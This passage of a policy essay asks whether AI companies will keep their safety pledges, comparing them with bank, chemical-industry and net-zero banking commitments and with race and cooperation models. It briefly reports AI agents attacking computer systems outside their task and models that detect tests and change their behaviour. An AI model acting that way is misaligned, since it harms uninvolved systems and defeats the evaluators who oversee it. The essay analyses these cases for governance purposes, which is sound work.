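| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments | Hardly, since a company can say that it tried |

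These pledges have deadlines, most of them less than two months away, so the companies will soon have a record of keeping or breaking them. But Stan points out that nothing requires the auditors to finish their work by a particular date. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then wait a year for the first finding.

It also matters which auditors the companies hire. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangements for independent assessment a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits of this kind, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but her question is a good one because an auditor that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy says that its reviewers should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.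 If the other five signatories adopted that rule, audits would be more credible.

The accord does not change the companies' existing promises about pausing. None of its five dated commitments requires anyone to hold back a model, whatever an auditor finds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027 to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development. A proposal for what governments should do would not commit Anthropic itself to slowing down.

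A second joint pledge followed on 4 December, when *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) announced a framework for what it calls a human-centred approach to AI. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the foundation, a British charity, ran the discussions that followed. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, including two companies that had not signed the White House accord.

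It is unclear whether anyone has signed the ten principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) calls several of the companies signatories, citing the BBC. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. If Faisal is right, a company that later ignored a principle could say it had only attended the meetings.

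## Whether the service record predicts what AI companies will do

The oldest frontier safety frameworks are only about three years old, and RBS kept its last-in-town pledge for longer than that before dropping it. Banks and call centres have a longer record than AI companies, but that record helps predict what AI companies will do only if their promises face similar pressures. The table compares six features that affect how long a promise lasts.

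| Feature | Branch or helpline pledge | AI safety commitment | Effect on the AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Mainly paying customers | Mainly the public | Less durable |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, by visiting or calling | Only in part | Less durable |
| Number of serious rivals | Often many | A handful | More durable |
| Prize for being first | Small | Possibly enormous | Less durable |
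| Can the company undo a lapse? | Usually, at a cost | Not after a leak or a disaster | Probably less durable |
| Does one firm's accident hurt its rivals? | Rarely, and they may gain | Often | More durable, if somebody enforces it |

The most important difference between service promises and safety commitments is probably who benefits. A customer who can't reach a person may take their money elsewhere, but most of the people a safety commitment protects have never paid the company anything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the problem with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. Bad brakes can also injure pedestrians, who don't choose the car, so a manufacturer that thinks only of its buyers will spend too little on brakes.

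A safety framework, like an insurer's promise that a doctor will read every file, is also harder to check than a helpline. It may be even harder to check than the insurer's promise. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A company could hand over all its records and still leave outsiders unsure how safe a model is, though they could at least check whether the company ran the tests it promised. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees. If these evaluators are free to publish what they find, Anthropic's promises will be easier to check than most banks' promises about loan decisions.

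Having few rivals should make restraint easier, because it usually takes less patience in a small group. But the number of AI companies that matter depends on whether Chinese companies count. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Elon Musk wants rival companies to test one another's models. His list has four American companies and "three or four" Chinese ones, for a total of eight or nine including his own.

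An insurer that automates a year before its rivals gains about a year's savings. An AI company that gets ahead may also win the researchers, data and computing power it needs to stay there. If its lead became permanent, rivals would have no later chance to punish it. But Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can copy the leader's research. They also doubt that the race has an endpoint at which one company wins.

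Commonwealth Bank cancelled its 45 job cuts within weeks, but a company that loses control of a dangerous model's weights can't get them back. Knowing that a mistake would be permanent should make a company more careful. But Commonwealth Bank and Klarna changed course after small, visible failures. An AI company that skips a precaution and suffers no harm may conclude that it never needed the precaution.

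An AI accident can discredit the whole industry, whereas a bank's reputation doesn't suffer when a rival closes a branch. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei urges every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own, and says that milder ones have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Because the risk to reputation is shared, each company has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, though it can still hope that they will take the expensive precautions.

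### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

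A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

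s = μ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. As the number of teams grows, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when μ is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
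| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In these examples, the danger increases with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about capability. A team has a reason to take fewer precautions if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30% of full precautions. The bottom row probably describes AI companies best, because they learn a lot about one another from each new release and the leading American ones are only months apart.

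Adding teams can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak and reckless one will win. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's race happens only once and has no customers, courts or regulators. The model's warning about information applies to capability, not precautions, so an evaluator who told the public only how careful a company was would not make its rivals more reckless. However, it is hard for a company to explain a precaution without revealing something about its AI model. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams that each cut safety a little, then a little more as the others respond, much as the Zurich students gradually reduced their contributions in the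 experiments on cooperation.

### When companies might cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, agree that competition can reduce safety, but they call it an open question whether an AI race would put companies in anything like a prisoner's dilemma. They point out that drug companies also race each other but don't compete to sell increasingly dangerous medicines. This is probably because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

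In their analysis, a company cooperates by developing AI responsibly and defects by cutting corners. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

A company's payoff is a if it and its rival both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Suppose these are worth 10, 2, 12 and 4. The company then gets 2 more by defecting, whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If fines or lost customers reduce the payoff from defecting alone from 12 to 9, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p, the probability that the rival cooperates, is above two-thirds. If the company also loses less when it cooperates alone, so that b is 3, p only has to exceed one-half.

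The five conditions that Askell and colleagues name correspond to the terms of this formula. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust one another (p), gain a lot from mutual care (a), lose little if a rival cheats (b), gain little by cheating themselves (c), and all suffer badly if everyone cheats (d).

This year's incident may have strengthened the last condition by showing what careless development could lead to. The gain from cheating is more of a problem, because a small increase in speed can change the ranking of companies that are months apart. Askell and colleagues also warned that very fast progress would make the race more like a game played only once. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation.

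In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The promise is unusual because it commits OpenAI to give way when a rival is careful. Most commitments that depend on competitors' behavior let a company do less when rivals are careless. OpenAI could easily postpone acting on its promise, because it would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough.

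Several proposals from this autumn would change the payoffs. In his September essay, Amodei asks companies to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. Outside evaluation could increase trust. He also calls for common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, followed by talks with authoritarian governments. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, considered it rare for the major labs to agree on something so important, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

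Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would make outside evaluators compulsory. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone can't change what companies do. Somebody must also require companies to fix the problems evaluators find. In the formula, an evaluator can raise p, but c falls only if cheating has a penalty.

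A separate question is whether mutual care would achieve as much as the companies hope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that belief is wrong, even companies that cooperate perfectly may end up with a dangerous technology.

### What happened to the chemical industry's code

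Industry codes that protect the public are a closer comparison than branch pledges. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

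The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members chose their own targets and graded themselves each year. In its first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. It weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

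Firms that joined tended to be dirtier than comparable firms that did not. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster, and in their main comparison members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak.

Over the same decade the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members' reductions sped up after 1990 while members' continued at about their earlier pace, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions could have wrongly credited the programme with the fall. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless firms look alike. They could compare members with non-members only because the law required factories to report their emissions. AI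 companies publish no comparable figures that would let anyone rank them by safety.

Nuclear power had a more successful code. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects American plants with the backing of a government regulator. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them.

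Responsible Care later became stricter, adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle (2002). King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective codes usually combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

The White House accord falls between the chemical and nuclear codes. It has few members and calls for outside audits, but no regulator backs the auditors yet. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering making the accord binding, and that threat may influence the companies more than the accord's wording.

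### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance came apart

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The alliance began in 2021 with 43 banks. By October 2024 it had 144, which together held 41% of the world's banking assets, according to IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance.

Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Five other large American banks followed by early January, and Canada's six largest left by the end of that month. In April 2025 the alliance stopped requiring banks to aim strictly for no more than 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left over the summer. In October the remaining members voted to close the alliance, ESG Dive reported, and its rules became optional guidance for any bank.

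The timing of the departures suggests a political cause. Jessop (2025) reports that some American lawmakers accused members of breaking competition law. ClimaTalk's *Dropouts* reports that Texas and ten other states had sued three large asset managers over similar climate commitments. BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates* found that none of the departing banks cited the political backlash, though a bank that feared a lawsuit would have had good reason not to mention it.

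In *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, Levy and Kaplan (2025) argue that most observers give politics too much weight. They think the alliance never made much business sense, because fossil fuels remain profitable. Research cited by LSE found that carbon-intensive industries account for more than 60% of the interest that banks earn from non-financial companies. Profit may explain why banks left so easily once membership also carried a legal risk. But it can't explain why six American banks left within weeks of one another, since fossil fuels were also profitable in 2021, when banks were joining.

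Share prices suggest that departures then made it harder for other banks to stay. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem's *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined, so investors apparently expected the promise to cost the banks money. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and found that leaving did not raise a bank's share price on average, but that remaining members' shares fell on several exit dates. This is better evidence that departures lead to more departures than anything in the history of bank branches. However, legal and political risk started the departures, and nothing suggests that a rival first undercut the departing banks on price.

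AI companies could face both pressures. Amodei concedes that some ways of coordinating the pace of AI are legally difficult and would need the government's support. The dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models showed that a government can penalise a company for a safety commitment as well as demand one. A forecast based only on competition would omit the government's role.

### Does safety sell?

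Chemical companies and banks bore most of the cost of their codes, which mainly benefited the public. Safety commitments might last longer if AI companies could charge for them. A business that lets AI agents handle its payments wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak data. Its insurer should want the same and might charge less to cover a more reliable model. An AI company with a reputation for safety could then charge a premium for quality, as a bank known for its branches can.

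Amodei wants AI companies to compete on safety. But the evidence in the November essay is mostly about recruits, with only a remark that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to stay true to its mission, which implies that safety is not always a commercial advantage.

There is little public evidence on how much buyers or insurers will pay for safer AI. Askell and colleagues explain why the amount could be less than the argument suggests. Buyers pay extra for safety only if they can judge it, and few can judge how safe a complex AI model is. Some disasters could also be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

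The argument is strongest when a failure would hurt the customer. Agents that attack the wrong computer systems harm the business that deployed them as well as everyone else. But a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon may still be reliable for an accountant, and blocking questions about pathogens may annoy customers who work in medicine. Customers may therefore help hold companies to promises about reliability, but they are less likely to reward a company for delaying a model to protect strangers.

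AI companies may also profit from safety regulation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage. Quartz read one of Amodei's essays about AI risk as partly a "positioning statement". It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive because safety rules usually cost small companies proportionately more. If testing cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half.

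A company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the public needs it. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, and Askell and colleagues treat the request as a response to a real problem, companies' weak incentive to pay for safeguards that protect other people. One way to judge such requests is to ask whom the rule would restrict first. Limits on how fast AI can improve itself would fall mainly on the leading companies, including Anthropic. Those companies would fare much better under a rule that required expensive paperwork from every developer.

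### Which predictions carry over

In both fields, promises with a near date and a clear test have lasted longer than open-ended ones. Nationwide has renewed its branch promise several times, and Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on schedule, while RBS dropped its pledge and Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. The date has to be close enough to matter to the people in charge. The banks' 2050 target was almost three decades away, and their alliance lasted four and a half years.

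This pattern is a fairly reliable guide to which promises will survive, but it doesn't prove that setting a date makes a company keep its promise. Companies may attach dates mainly to promises they expect to keep easily, and publishing a report costs much less than delaying a model.

Companies also tend to narrow a promise before they drop it. The banking alliance loosened its temperature target six months before it closed. Anthropic allowed itself to match a rival's weaker safeguards more than a year before it withdrew its general promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have added similar clauses and may never go further. A change of wording is therefore a useful warning, though the six American banks left the alliance without one.

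How often service promises failed is a poor guide to whether AI companies will keep theirs. RBS dropped its pledge mainly because fewer people were using its branches, but nothing similar reduces the public's need for protection from a dangerous model. Nationwide's experience is no more reassuring. It drew new customers into its branches while rivals were closing theirs, but the people put at risk when an AI company drops a safeguard can't protect themselves by switching to a more careful company.

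All these predictions depend on a few companies that watch and imitate one another. We can be fairly confident that AI commitments that are expensive, open-ended and hard to check will weaken first. It is much harder to predict whether a leading company would hold back a finished model for months while a careless rival caught up, because no pledge about branches or helplines ever required a company to risk so much.

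The White House accord will be an early test. If the companies follow the pattern, they will hire their auditors on time, but the findings will be late or uninformative.
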